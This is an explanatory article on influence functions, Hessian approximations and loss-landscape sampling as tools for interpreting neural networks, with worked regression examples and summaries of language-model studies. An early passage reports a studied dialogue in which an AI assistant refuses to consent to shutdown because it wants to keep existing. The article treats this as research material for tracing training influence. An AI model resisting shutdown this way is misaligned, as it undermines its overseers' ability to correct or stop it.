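# Influence functions and loss-landscape geometry as tools for understanding what neural networks have learned

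## What these measurements ask of a trained network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them in small steps until the network predicts its training data well. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After training, its developers have a file of millions or billions of numbers, with no labels explaining what any of them do.

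Influence functions and loss-landscape sampling are two families of measurements for finding out what such a network has learned. Neither traces the computation step by step. Both start from the network's errors on particular pieces of data, and estimate how those errors would change if the data or the parameters were slightly different. They address three questions about a trained language model:

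- Which training examples made it answer this way?
- How tightly does the data pin down its parameters?
- Which of its parts respond to which kind of text?

### What an answer looks like

Influence functions rank training passages by their estimated effect on a model's output. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined a dialogue in which an AI assistant refuses a user's request to consent to being shut down, writing that it would like to go on existing and learning. For each of millions of candidate passages from the training data, they estimated how adding it to the training set would change the probability of that reply. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the crew to stay. The second was a story about a man struggling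 to survive in a desert. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but almost none of its meaning.

A list like this helps distinguish copying from something more abstract, which is impossible from the reply alone. However, the assistant in the dialogue was a fine-tuned model (one trained further after the main run), while the calculation used a model without that extra training. The search also covered only a fraction of the training text, so it may have missed more influential passages.

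A single number can describe how tightly the data constrain a network's weights. This matters because two networks can predict equally well even though one has memorized its data, using much of its capacity, and the other has found a general rule that needs few of its weights. A rough way to tell them apart is to compress each network by rounding every weight to fewer digits until the error grows by a fixed amount. The more coarsely the weights can be rounded, the less tightly the data constrain them. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the results with estimates of the local learning coefficient, which is larger when the trained weights have less room to move without raising the error. Models with larger coefficients tended to compress less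 well, and for rounding the relation was linear over a large part of training. Nobody knows the true coefficient of a large language model, so an independent check on the estimates is useful. However, both quantities change during training, and this shared drift could account for some of the agreement.

Most current language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of parts. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the numbers at each token position separately. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a small transformer with 3 million parameters, sixteen attention heads and no MLP layers. They estimated how each head would respond if one token, in its context, counted slightly more in the data. These estimates form a table with a row for every token and a column for every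 head.

The strongest pattern in that table was common to all the heads. The second strongest separated the five heads that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit from the other eleven. The induction circuit continues repeated sequences. If "Prior Art" has occurred before and "Prior" comes up again, the circuit raises the probability of "Art". The same division appeared in each of four separately trained copies, but it accounted for only a small part of the variation, under 2% in one layer and under 0.5% in the other.

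More familiar interpretability methods work with activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes on a given text. Researchers can look for patterns in them that accompany a topic or a grammatical form. They can also ablate part of the network, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measure how much worse the predictions get. Ablation puts the network into a state that never occurred in training, and later layers sometimes compensate for the missing part. Baker and colleagues instead change the weights slightly and record which errors change together. Their scores correlate only very weakly with the damage from ablation, so the two methods measure different things.

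The overlap with methods that read activations is larger. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) grouped 780,000 tokens by how the attention heads of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model respond to them. They found 510 groups, such as words that open a sentence or the exponent 2 in a formula. Half of the groups matched a feature from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations into a small number of recurring patterns. Those autoencoders came from a different Pythia model with 70 million parameters, so the unmatched half is hard to interpret.

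Influence functions differ from both because they relate the network to its training data. In a talk on Anthropic's *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, the speaker places them between observing a model's outputs, which are compatible with many explanations, and reconstructing its whole computation, which he considers very ambitious. He thinks the approaches could be combined by first finding the influential passages, then examining which units in the network they change.

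### The loss surface

All of these measurements start from the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts an example. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average loss over the data depends on the parameters, so we can picture it as a landscape where each setting of the parameters is a location and the average loss there is the height.

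A model with only two parameters, $u$ and $v$, is enough to show the main features. Let it predict a number $y$ from two inputs, $a$ and $b$, by the formula $ua + v^2b$. Suppose that the data contain no pattern, so that $y$ is pure noise around zero, and that the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance one. Taking half the squared error as the loss, the average over plenty of data is

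$$L(u,v) = L(0,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}v^4.$$

The lowest point is at $u = v = 0$. Moving $u$ away from it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005. Moving $v$ by the same distance raises it by 0.00005, a hundredth as much. So the surface is steep in the $u$ direction and flat in the $v$ direction.

The gradient is the list of slopes at a location, one for each parameter. Training repeatedly computes the gradient on a small batch of data and takes a step downhill. The gradient is zero at a minimum, where no small step lowers the loss. Large networks rarely get that far, because developers stop training earlier. Researchers study a checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters from some moment in training.

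Curvature is the rate at which the slope itself changes. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it holds the curvature in every direction. At the minimum of the toy model it is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue in the direction $v$ because the loss rises there only as a fourth power, which second derivatives do not detect. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) describes this as a general limitation of Hessian summaries, which can count flat directions but cannot distinguish those where the loss rises slowly from those where it never rises. More immediately, classical influence functions require the inverse of the Hessian, which does not exist when an eigenvalue is zero.

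The Fisher information is a matrix that describes how fast the network's predictions change as the parameters move. In the toy model it equals the Hessian at the minimum, including the zero. The zero appears because $v$ enters the prediction as a square, and the slope of a square at zero is zero. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if different parameters always give different predictions and its Fisher information has no such zeros anywhere. Every other model is singular, or degenerate. The toy model meets neither condition, since $v$ and $-v$ also give identical predictions. Neural networks are also degenerate and have far more flat directions than the toy model.

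### From one point to a cloud of points

Evaluating the loss at many nearby points reveals the slow rise along $v$ that derivatives at a single point don't show. Bayesian statistics provides a rule for choosing those points. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over parameters before any data are seen, and multiplies it by the probability of the data under each parameter setting. The result, rescaled to add up to one, is the posterior.

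The posterior over all possible parameters of a large network is out of reach, and it would describe many networks besides the one under study. Lau and colleagues therefore keep the distribution close to the trained parameters $w^*$:

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples. The first term favours low loss, and the second, which replaces the prior, penalizes distance from $w^*$. The localization strength $\gamma$ sets the strength of this penalty. The inverse temperature $\beta$, a term from physics, controls how strongly the distribution concentrates in regions of low loss, with small $\beta$ (high temperature) spreading it more widely.

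In the toy model, with $n\beta$ at 100 and $\gamma$ small enough to ignore, the probability density drops to about 61% of its peak at a distance of 0.1 along $u$ and 0.32 along $v$. With $n\beta$ at 10,000, the distances are 0.01 and 0.1. The cloud shrinks in both directions but much more slowly in the flat one, and the local learning coefficient quantifies this difference in rates. The cloud's shape also depends on the settings. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, concede that $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are part of the definition of what they measure, and that there is no rigorous account of how to choose them.

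Researchers mostly use the cloud to compute covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls. In the toy model, a point in the cloud with $u$ slightly above zero gives better predictions for two examples with $b = 0$ and $y = 1$, one with $a = 1$ and the other with $a = 2$, so their losses fall together. The loss on an example with $a = -1$ and the same $y$ rises. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, Kreer and colleagues found that the loss on "She" moves with the loss on its French translation, "elle".

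By the fluctuation–dissipation theorem from statistical physics, the covariance of two quantities in an undisturbed system is proportional to the response of one to a small push on the other. Covariances therefore let one estimate the effect of changing the data without making the change.

In *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, Elliott and Murfet (2026) illustrate this with a simulated magnet, a 20-by-20 grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. They put a wall down the middle, with a gap of one site, and measured how a single spin on the left covaries with the total of each half. At intermediate temperatures, the ratio of the spin's covariance with its own half to its covariance with the other half peaked at more than 25, so someone who had never seen the grid could infer the wall from these measurements. Near the critical temperature, where correlations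 extend across the whole grid, the ratio fell towards 1 and the wall could no longer be detected, which shows that a badly chosen temperature can hide real structure.

### Notation

Among the main papers, Grosse and colleagues, Lau and colleagues, and Baker and colleagues average the losses, while Kreer and colleagues sum them. Summing makes the Hessian $n$ times larger and a classical influence score $n$ times smaller, but doesn't change the ranking of examples. From here on, $L$ is an average.

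| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $w$, $w^*$ | parameters in general; parameters of the checkpoint under study, whether or not it is an exact minimum |
| $\ell_z(w)$ | loss on one example $z$ |
| $L(w)$ | average loss over the data, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_{z_i}(w)$ |
| $H$ | Hessian of $L$ at $w^*$ |
| $\phi(w)$ | observable: any number computed from the parameters, such as the loss on a query |
| $\beta$, $\gamma$ | inverse temperature; localization strength |
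| $\lambda$ | local learning coefficient |
| $\delta$ | damping, a constant added to the diagonal of $H$ so that an inverse exists |

The letters $\lambda$ and $\beta$ change meaning between papers. Grosse and colleagues write $\lambda$ for damping, and Kreer and colleagues also use $\beta$, with a subscript, for the weight of a single training example. The theory papers distinguish the average loss over the $n$ training examples from the population loss, which is the average over the whole source the examples came from. Their theorems concern the population loss, but their estimates rely on samples.

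### The working hypothesis

The sampling methods assume that data shapes the loss surface and that the surface near the trained weights reflects the network's internal structure. The mathematics above does not establish this. The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues for a longer version, in which patterns in the data shape the surface, the surface steers training, training builds internal structure, and that structure determines how the network behaves on new inputs. This chain is a hypothesis to be tested. Classical influence functions do not depend on it, because they are only meant to predict the effect of a small change in the data.

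Data shape the loss surface almost by definition, because the surface is an average over the data. Suppose we add a pattern to the toy model's data, so that $y$ is now a quarter of $b$ plus noise. The minimum moves to $v = \tfrac{1}{2}$ (or $-\tfrac{1}{2}$), and the curvature along $v$ at the minimum rises from 0 to 1 as the model begins to use $b$. But the curvature along $u$ was 1 all along, and the model doesn't use $a$ in either case. The data constrain $u$ to zero as tightly as they now constrain $v$ to one half. Steepness therefore shows that the data constrain a parameter, but working out what the parameter is for takes further evidence.

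A second gap lies between the theory and ordinary training. Most of the theorems describe how a Bayesian posterior changes as data accumulate, but developers train networks by gradient descent, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge need not find the parameters where the posterior concentrates. The hypothesis therefore has to be tested on real networks. It gains support when measurements of the loss surface pick out parts of a network that other methods had already identified, as with the induction circuit. Finding two networks that have matching loss surfaces around their trained weights but compute their answers differently would count against it.

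## The influence function in classical statistics

In the 1960s and 1970s, statisticians worked out how averages and regression lines with a few parameters respond to a small change in the data.

### Hampel's influence curve

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a number, such as the mean or the median. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimator as a function whose input is a whole probability distribution, and studied its first derivative. Take a distribution $F$ and an estimator $T$. Replace a small fraction $t$ of $F$ with contamination, all of it at a single value $x$. The influence curve is the change in the estimate per unit of contamination, as the contamination shrinks to nothing:

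$$\mathrm{IC}(x) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T\big((1-t)F + t\,\delta_x\big) - T(F)}{t}.$$

Here $\delta_x$ is the distribution with all its probability at $x$. For the mean, the influence function is $x$ minus the mean of $F$, which is unbounded, so a single extreme value can shift the mean by any amount. For the median of a normal distribution with standard deviation one, it is about 1.25 for every $x$ above the median and −1.25 for every $x$ below, no matter how far away $x$ is.

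Robust statistics studies estimators that hold up when the data depart somewhat from the assumed model, and a bounded influence curve is one of the properties sought in them. A standard illustration is the astronomer Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light, two of which are far too low. On the scale statisticians use for these data, dropping the two low readings raises the mean from 26.2 to 27.75. A trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the readings, rises only from 27.43 to 27.67.

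Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, reached the same derivative from the jackknife, a method for estimating the variance or bias of an estimate by omitting each observation in turn and recomputing. He noted that omitting an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. He instead gave it slightly less weight than the others and took the limit as the difference went to zero. Leave-one-out retraining, which means fitting again without one example, gives the total change in the estimate as that example's weight falls from full to zero, while the derivative gives the rate of change at full weight.

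### Deriving the formula

We estimate the parameters $w^*$ by minimizing an average loss $L(w)$, in which each of the $n$ examples has weight $1/n$. If we raise the weight of one example $z$ by $\varepsilon$, we instead minimize $L(w) + \varepsilon\,\ell_z(w)$. We call the minimizer $w(\varepsilon)$, with $w(0) = w^*$. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$.

The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

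$$\nabla L(w(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_z(w(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

This step assumes that the trained parameters $w^*$ are an exact minimum, since otherwise the equation fails at $\varepsilon = 0$. It also assumes that there is only one minimum near $w^*$ for each small $\varepsilon$, since otherwise $w(\varepsilon)$ could refer to several points.

Next, differentiate both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$. This takes second derivatives of the loss, so the loss must be smooth enough to have them and they must be continuous. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the result is

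$$H\,\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla \ell_z(w^*) = 0.$$

Solving for $dw/d\varepsilon$ requires an invertible Hessian:

$$\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell_z(w^*).$$

The implicit function theorem justifies treating $w(\varepsilon)$ as a smooth curve. Given a smooth loss, an exact minimum and an invertible Hessian, it guarantees exactly one solution near $w^*$ for every sufficiently small $\varepsilon$. The uniqueness assumption therefore follows from the other three, but only close to $w^*$.

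The last step is the chain rule, which carries the change in parameters over to an observable $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{IF}(z, \phi) = \frac{d\phi(w(\varepsilon))}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} = -\nabla\phi(w^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(w^*).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient of the example's loss is the push the example exerts on the parameters. The inverse Hessian turns that push into a displacement, which is large in flat directions and small in sharply curved ones. The gradient of the observable turns the displacement into a change in $\phi$. If $\phi$ is the loss on a query, a negative score means giving $z$ more weight would improve the model's prediction on it.

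Everything up to here is exact, because it concerns only a derivative. To predict the effect of removing $z$, we multiply the score by $-1/n$, which assumes that the change in $z$'s weight is small. The prediction also assumes that retraining would end at the minimum near $w^*$. Kreer and colleagues note that the classical influence depends on which minimum one starts from. A linear regression normally has only one minimum, so statisticians rarely had to worry about this.

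For the mean, the formula reproduces Hampel's result. The mean minimizes the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}(x-w)^2$, for which $H = 1$ and the gradient for one value is $-(x - w)$, so the influence on $w$ is $x - w$. The smoothness assumption rules out the median, which minimizes the average absolute error, because that function has a kink at every data point. With an odd number of distinct values, the median sits on one of these kinks, and a small enough change in a value's weight doesn't move it, although removing a value usually does.

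The toy model from the previous section, which predicts $ua + v^2b$, violates the invertibility assumption. Suppose we give extra weight $\varepsilon$ to an example with $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $y = 1$. The equation for the response of $v$ is then $0 \cdot dv/d\varepsilon = 0$, which any number satisfies. Minimizing directly gives $v = \pm\sqrt{\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)}$, so the minimum is also no longer unique. An extra weight of 0.01 moves $v$ by about 0.1 in either direction, and the slope at $\varepsilon = 0$ is infinite. Practitioners usually handle a missing inverse by damping.

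### A regression through three points

Fit the line $y = wx$ to the points $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$, taking half the squared error as the loss. The average loss is lowest at

$$w^* = \frac{\sum x_i y_i}{\sum x_i^2} = \frac{1 + 4 + 18}{1 + 4 + 9} = \frac{23}{14} \approx 1.643.$$

Its second derivative is $H = 14/3$. At the third point, the residual (the actual $y$ minus the fitted one) is $6 - 3w^* = 15/14$. The gradient of that point's loss is $-3$ times the residual, or $-45/14$. Taking $w$ itself as the observable,

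$$\frac{dw}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{3}{14}\times\left(-\frac{45}{14}\right) = \frac{135}{196} \approx 0.689.$$

Removing the point means $\varepsilon = -1/3$, so the formula predicts that $w$ will fall by 0.230. The two remaining points lie exactly on the line $y = x$, so $w$ actually falls by 0.643, to 1. The prediction has the right sign but is too small by a factor of 2.8.

The same calculation for all three points gives:

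| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | Predicted change in $w$ | Actual change in $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | −0.643 | 1/14 | +0.046 | +0.049 |
| $(2,2)$ | −1.286 | 4/14 | +0.184 | +0.257 |
| $(3,6)$ | +1.071 | 9/14 | −0.230 | −0.643 |

The line fits the point $(2,2)$ worst, but $(3,6)$ has the most influence. The predictions in the fourth column can also be used for Jaeckel's original purpose, estimating standard errors. The square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.30, is the infinitesimal jackknife's estimate of the standard error of $w$.

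Work on language models mostly uses the formula to predict the change in a query's loss, which adds a further approximation because it treats the loss as linear in the parameters. For the query $(4,4)$, the loss at $w^*$ is 3.31, and removing $(3,6)$ reduces it to zero. The formula predicts a fall of 2.36. This looks more accurate than the prediction for $w$ itself, but only because two errors partly cancel. The formula underestimates the movement of $w$ by a factor of 2.8, and the linear approximation overstates the effect of that movement on the loss by a factor of 2. An accurate prediction for one query is therefore weak evidence that the formula predicts the change in the parameters correctly.

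### Leverage, and the step from a derivative to a deletion

In a linear regression, the leverage $h_i$ of an example is the amount by which its fitted value rises when its own $y$ rises by one. For a line through the origin, it equals $x_i^2 / \sum_j x_j^2$, which is 9/14 for the third point. If that point's $y$ went from 6 to 7, its fitted value would rise by about 0.64.

Leverage accounts for the whole gap between the predicted and actual changes in $w$. The third point contributes 9 of the 14 units in $\sum x_i^2$, and hence most of the curvature that holds $w$ in place. The influence formula uses the curvature with the point at full weight. As the point loses weight the curvature falls, and each further reduction moves $w$ by more than the last. If the third point keeps a share $k$ of its original weight, the fit is

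$$w(k) = \frac{5 + 18k}{5 + 9k}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dk} = \frac{45}{(5 + 9k)^2}.$$

The slope is 0.230 at full weight and 1.8 at zero weight, nearly eight times as steep. Removing a tenth of the point's weight lowers $w$ by 0.0245, while the formula predicts 0.0230. Removing half lowers $w$ by 0.169, while the formula predicts 0.115.

For any linear least-squares fit, the actual effect of a deletion on the parameters is the predicted effect multiplied by $1/(1 - h_i)$. For the third point, this factor is $1/(1 - 9/14) = 2.8$. The leverages $h_i$ add up to the number of parameters $p$, so their average is $p/n$. A regression with 10 parameters and 10,000 examples has an average leverage of 0.001, so for a typical example the derivative closely approximates the effect of a deletion. The approximation can be poor when there are few examples per parameter. If an example has a leverage of one, the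 remaining data do not determine the parameters.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, used the exact factor rather than the derivative. His aim was a single number for the effect of deleting each observation, which at first sight would take $n + 1$ separate regressions. The leverage identity reduces this to one. Cook's distance measures how far the whole set of estimated parameters moves, relative to its statistical uncertainty:

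$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1 - h_i}.$$

Here $t_i$ is the studentized residual, the residual divided by its standard error. The first factor is large when the model fits the observation badly, and the second is large when the observation has high leverage.

One of Cook's examples was a data set that relates US employment to six economic variables over the sixteen years from 1947 to 1962. The year 1951 had the largest distance, 0.61. Removing it would move the estimates to the edge of their 35% confidence region, whereas Cook suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis, removing any one observation should keep the estimates within about the 10% region. The year 1956 had the largest studentized residual and 1962 had the highest leverage, so neither measure alone would have singled out 1951.

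Cook's table contains enough information to repeat the calculation with the derivative instead of deletion. The leverage of 1951 comes to about 0.62, so the derivative understates its effect by a factor of 2.6. For 1962 the factor is 3.2. The derivative also changes the ranking. It puts 1956 and 1950 ahead of 1951, and moves 1962 from second place to about sixth. This is an extreme case, with seven parameters and sixteen observations, but most users of influence functions want rankings, and the derivative ranks high-leverage examples too low.

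Whether this counts as an error depends on the question. Cook (1986), in *Assessment of Local Influence*, argued that deletion is the right test for gross mistakes, where an observation is either sound or worthless. A milder worry, such as that an observation is somewhat noisier than the model assumes, corresponds to a small change in its weight. Cook plotted two hypothetical observations that have exactly the same effect when deleted, though the curvatures he gives imply leverages of 0.95 and 0.01. For a small change in weight, the low-leverage observation shifts the fitted values about twenty times as far as the other.

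Both approaches examine one observation at a time, so they can miss the influence of a group, a problem statisticians call masking. Suppose the three-point data set contained $(3,6)$ twice. The fitted slope would be 1.783. Removing one copy lowers it by only 0.140, because the other copy still keeps the slope high, but removing both lowers it by 0.783.

### Finding outliers and explaining a model

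In *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982), Cook and Weisberg reviewed the deletion diagnostics of the time and described attempts to derive them from Hampel's influence curve. Papers on neural networks often cite this book and Cook's 1977 article as the origin of influence functions. Kreer and colleagues cite both for the idea of an infinitesimal change to the training data, although the 1977 article is about deleting whole observations. Cook came to doubt that the influence curve was a useful foundation for diagnostics. In 1986 he wrote that it "may be more of a hindrance than a help", because one has to construct the curve, choose among its several finite-sample versions, and decide how to reduce a vector to a single number.

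These statisticians wanted to know whether they could trust an estimate. In robust statistics, high influence is a weakness of the estimator, and the remedy is to use a different one. In regression diagnostics, it is a reason to check an observation for mistakes and correct or remove it if there are any. Someone explaining a model usually takes the training data as given, mistakes included, and asks what the model learned from it, so high influence is itself the finding.

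That purpose requires a more informative score. An analyst looking for bad data only needs the score to identify which observations to examine by hand. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War, but his method was useful whether or not the war explained that year's influence. He also gave four hypothetical observations with identical distances, ranging from a small residual with very high leverage to a large residual with low leverage. Two of them could be outliers in $y$, while an analyst would have to study the inputs to find out why the other two mattered. Equal scores can therefore have different causes even in linear regression, where the residual and leverage are known exactly.

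The two purposes also tend to call for different observables. A regression coefficient often has a meaning, such as the change in employment that goes with a change in prices, so it made sense for Cook to measure movement in the parameters. Individual weights in a neural network have no such meaning, so an explanation has to concern something the network does. Cook's 1977 article also extended his distance to the prediction at any chosen input, which is close to the modern practice of scoring training examples against a query. He showed that, when changes are measured relative to each prediction's standard error, deleting an observation moves no prediction more than the one at that observation's own inputs. An observation that barely changes the prediction at its own inputs therefore cannot change any other prediction much by this measure, and a statistician could rule it out without choosing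 a query.

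## Computing influence functions for neural networks, and what they have shown

The influence formula requires the inverse of the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every parameter. Cook's employment regression had seven parameters, so its Hessian has 49 entries. For a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries. At four bytes each, they would take up four million terabytes, while the network itself fits in four gigabytes. The number of operations needed to invert a matrix by standard methods grows with the cube of its width, so inverting this one would take around $10^{27}$ operations.

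The Hessian is very large, and it has no inverse when the loss is flat in some directions. The curvature can also be negative in some directions if the checkpoint has not reached a minimum. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a similar matrix that always has an inverse, then estimate the product they need without writing out the whole matrix.

### Damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix

Damping adds a positive constant $\delta$ to every diagonal entry. In a direction with curvature $h$, the formula then divides the example's push by $h + \delta$ instead of $h$. This hardly matters in steep directions, where $h$ is much larger than $\delta$, but it keeps the predicted movement in flat directions finite. Kreer and colleagues note that damping has the same effect as adding to the training loss a penalty on squared distance from $w^*$.

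Damping adds almost no computation and doesn't require leaving out any layers, but the choice of $\delta$ affects the scores. Grosse and colleagues set $\delta$ for each layer to a tenth of that layer's average curvature. This preserves 91% of the undamped response in a direction of average curvature, but only 9% in a direction with a hundredth of that curvature.

The damped formula can give a finite answer that is still wrong. In the toy model $ua + v^2b$, a small extra weight on one example moved $v$ by about 0.1. But the formula predicts no movement in $v$ for any value of $\delta$, because the gradient of that example's loss has no component along $v$ at $v = 0$.

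Damping alone also fails when some curvature is more negative than $\delta$ can offset. The Gauss–Newton matrix, $G$, avoids this. A parameter affects the loss by changing the network's output, which in turn changes the loss. With one parameter $w$ and one output $f$, the second derivative is

$$\frac{d^2\ell}{dw^2} = \ell''(f)\,f'(w)^2 + \ell'(f)\,f''(w).$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix $G$ keeps the first term and drops the second, which is equivalent to treating the output as a linear function of the parameters. With squared error or the usual language-model loss, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $G + \delta I$ (where $I$ is the identity matrix) has an inverse for any $\delta > 0$.

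The difference matters when a checkpoint is not at a minimum. In the version of the toy model where $y$ is a quarter of $b$ plus noise, if training stops at $u = 0$ and $v = 0.1$, the true curvature along $v$ is −0.44. Dividing by it would reverse the sign of the prediction, so an example that pushes $v$ up would appear to push it down. The Gauss–Newton value is +0.04, so dividing by it gives the correct sign.

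For a language model, $G$ equals the Fisher information, so researchers can estimate it by sampling next tokens from the model's predictions, computing the gradients of their log-probabilities, and averaging the products of those gradients. Because $G$ relies on a linear approximation, it cannot represent learning in which several weight matrices have to change together. Grosse and colleagues give the formation of induction heads as an example. $G$ is also as large as the Hessian, so the problem of size remains.

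### Iterative methods

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to deep learning. For each query, the method first multiplies the inverse matrix by the query's gradient. Each training example's score is then minus the dot product of the result with that example's gradient. Multiplying in this order requires only one difficult calculation per query, however many training examples there are.

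A computer can multiply $G$ by a vector at roughly the cost of a gradient, without storing $G$. To get from there to the inverse, Koh and Liang used an algorithm called LiSSA, which extends a familiar series to matrices. For a number $c$ between 0 and 2,

$$\frac{1}{c} = 1 + (1-c) + (1-c)^2 + \dots$$

With $c = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. For a vector $q$, LiSSA starts from $r_0 = q$ and repeats

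$$r_j = q + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde G + \delta I)\big)\,r_{j-1},$$

where $\tilde G$ is an estimate of $G$ from a small batch of data and $\alpha$ is a step size. After enough repetitions, $\alpha r_j$ approximates $(G + \delta I)^{-1}q$.

The step size has to be small enough for the direction of highest curvature, which makes progress slow in the others. In a direction with a thousandth of that curvature, about 37% of the error remains after a thousand steps. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, and the whole process has to be repeated for every new query. LiSSA can cover all layers, but Koh and Liang and several later groups used only the last one to save time. According to Grosse and colleagues, the largest networks anyone had applied influence functions to before 2023 were vision transformers with 300 million parameters.

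### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) avoids this iteration by using a simplified version of $G$ that is easy to invert. It came from research on faster training algorithms, and Grosse and colleagues adapted it to influence functions for large language models.

Consider a layer that multiplies $M$ inputs by a matrix of weights to produce $P$ outputs. For one token, the gradient for each weight is the product of an input and the gradient at an output. Each entry of $G$ for this layer is therefore an average of products of four numbers, two inputs and two output gradients. The simpler method K-FAC averages the inputs and the output gradients separately, as though they were independent:

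$$G_{\text{layer}} \approx A \otimes S.$$

Here $A$ is the $M \times M$ matrix of average products of inputs, and $S$ is the $P \times P$ matrix of average products of output gradients. The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. K-FAC also sets to zero all entries of $G$ that link different layers.

A layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million weights, so its exact block of $G$ has $4.5 \times 10^{15}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 285 million. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so inverting the product only requires inverting these two smaller matrices.

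The independence assumption can be far off. Suppose a squared input and a squared output gradient are both 2 on half of the tokens and both 0 on the other half. The average of their product is 2, but the product of their averages is 1. EK-FAC corrects for this by measuring the average squared gradient along each direction given by the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, and using these measurements in place of the eigenvalues of $A \otimes S$. The directions still come from the K-FAC approximation, so some error remains however much data one uses.

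Text adds a complication because a sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the average square of that sum is 512 times the single-token value if the gradients are independent, and $512^2$ times if they are identical. Grosse and colleagues fitted $A$ and $S$ as though the tokens were independent, then measured the eigenvalues with the full sums.

Grosse and colleagues had to fit EK-FAC only once per model, and each query then took just a few matrix multiplications. The main drawback is memory use. For the layer above, the method stores 5.25 numbers for every weight. For their largest model, they saved memory by splitting $A$ and $S$ into two blocks each. In a test on their smallest model, splitting the matrices into blocks changed the scores only slightly.

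EK-FAC works only on linear and convolutional layers. Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the MLP layers and treated the attention weights, token embeddings and normalization layers as fixed. Their scores therefore miss any influence that acts by changing the attention weights. Recent work, including *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), has also used only the MLP layers.

### Random projection

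*TRAK* (Park et al., 2023) shrinks the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which compresses it to a few thousand numbers while approximately preserving the dot products between gradients. With 4,096 numbers per gradient, the matrix to invert has only about 17 million entries.

TRAK also treats the network's output as linear in its parameters, and it averages scores over several separately trained copies of the network. Each copy needs its own training run and gradients, which takes a lot of compute for a large language model. TRAK can include every layer, but the projection mixes the parameters, so the result no longer shows which layers an influence came from.

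Compression may also lose information that matters. Grosse and colleagues doubted that one could search for influential sequences with low-dimensional projections, because multiplying by the inverse matrix makes most directions in parameter space about equally important.

### The first large study of language models

Grosse and colleagues studied four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They estimated influence on the log-probability of a completion given a prompt. With EK-FAC, the inverse took little compute, but they still needed the gradient of every candidate sequence. Calculating gradients for the whole training set would have taken as much compute as training the model.

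They first narrowed the candidates to 10,000 per query with a version of BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. This excluded the training passages they most wanted to find, those that resemble the query in meaning but not in wording. They then switched to scanning unfiltered text, computing each training gradient once and comparing it with dozens of queries. Compressing the query gradients to fit them in memory barely changed the scores. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, after estimating that about 5 million would usually yield ten sequences as influential as the ten best from the BM25 search.

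Retraining the models to check the scores would have taken too much compute, so Grosse and colleagues compared the scores with the proximal Bregman response function. This is the result of adjusting the trained weights to fit one example better, with penalties for changing the weights or the predictions on other data. They tested small regression and image-classification networks, and the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC matched this target better than a plain dot product of gradients did and about as well as LiSSA, and it was orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA over several queries. These tests support the approximation of the inverse but, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, do not establish that the target itself captures what happens in training.

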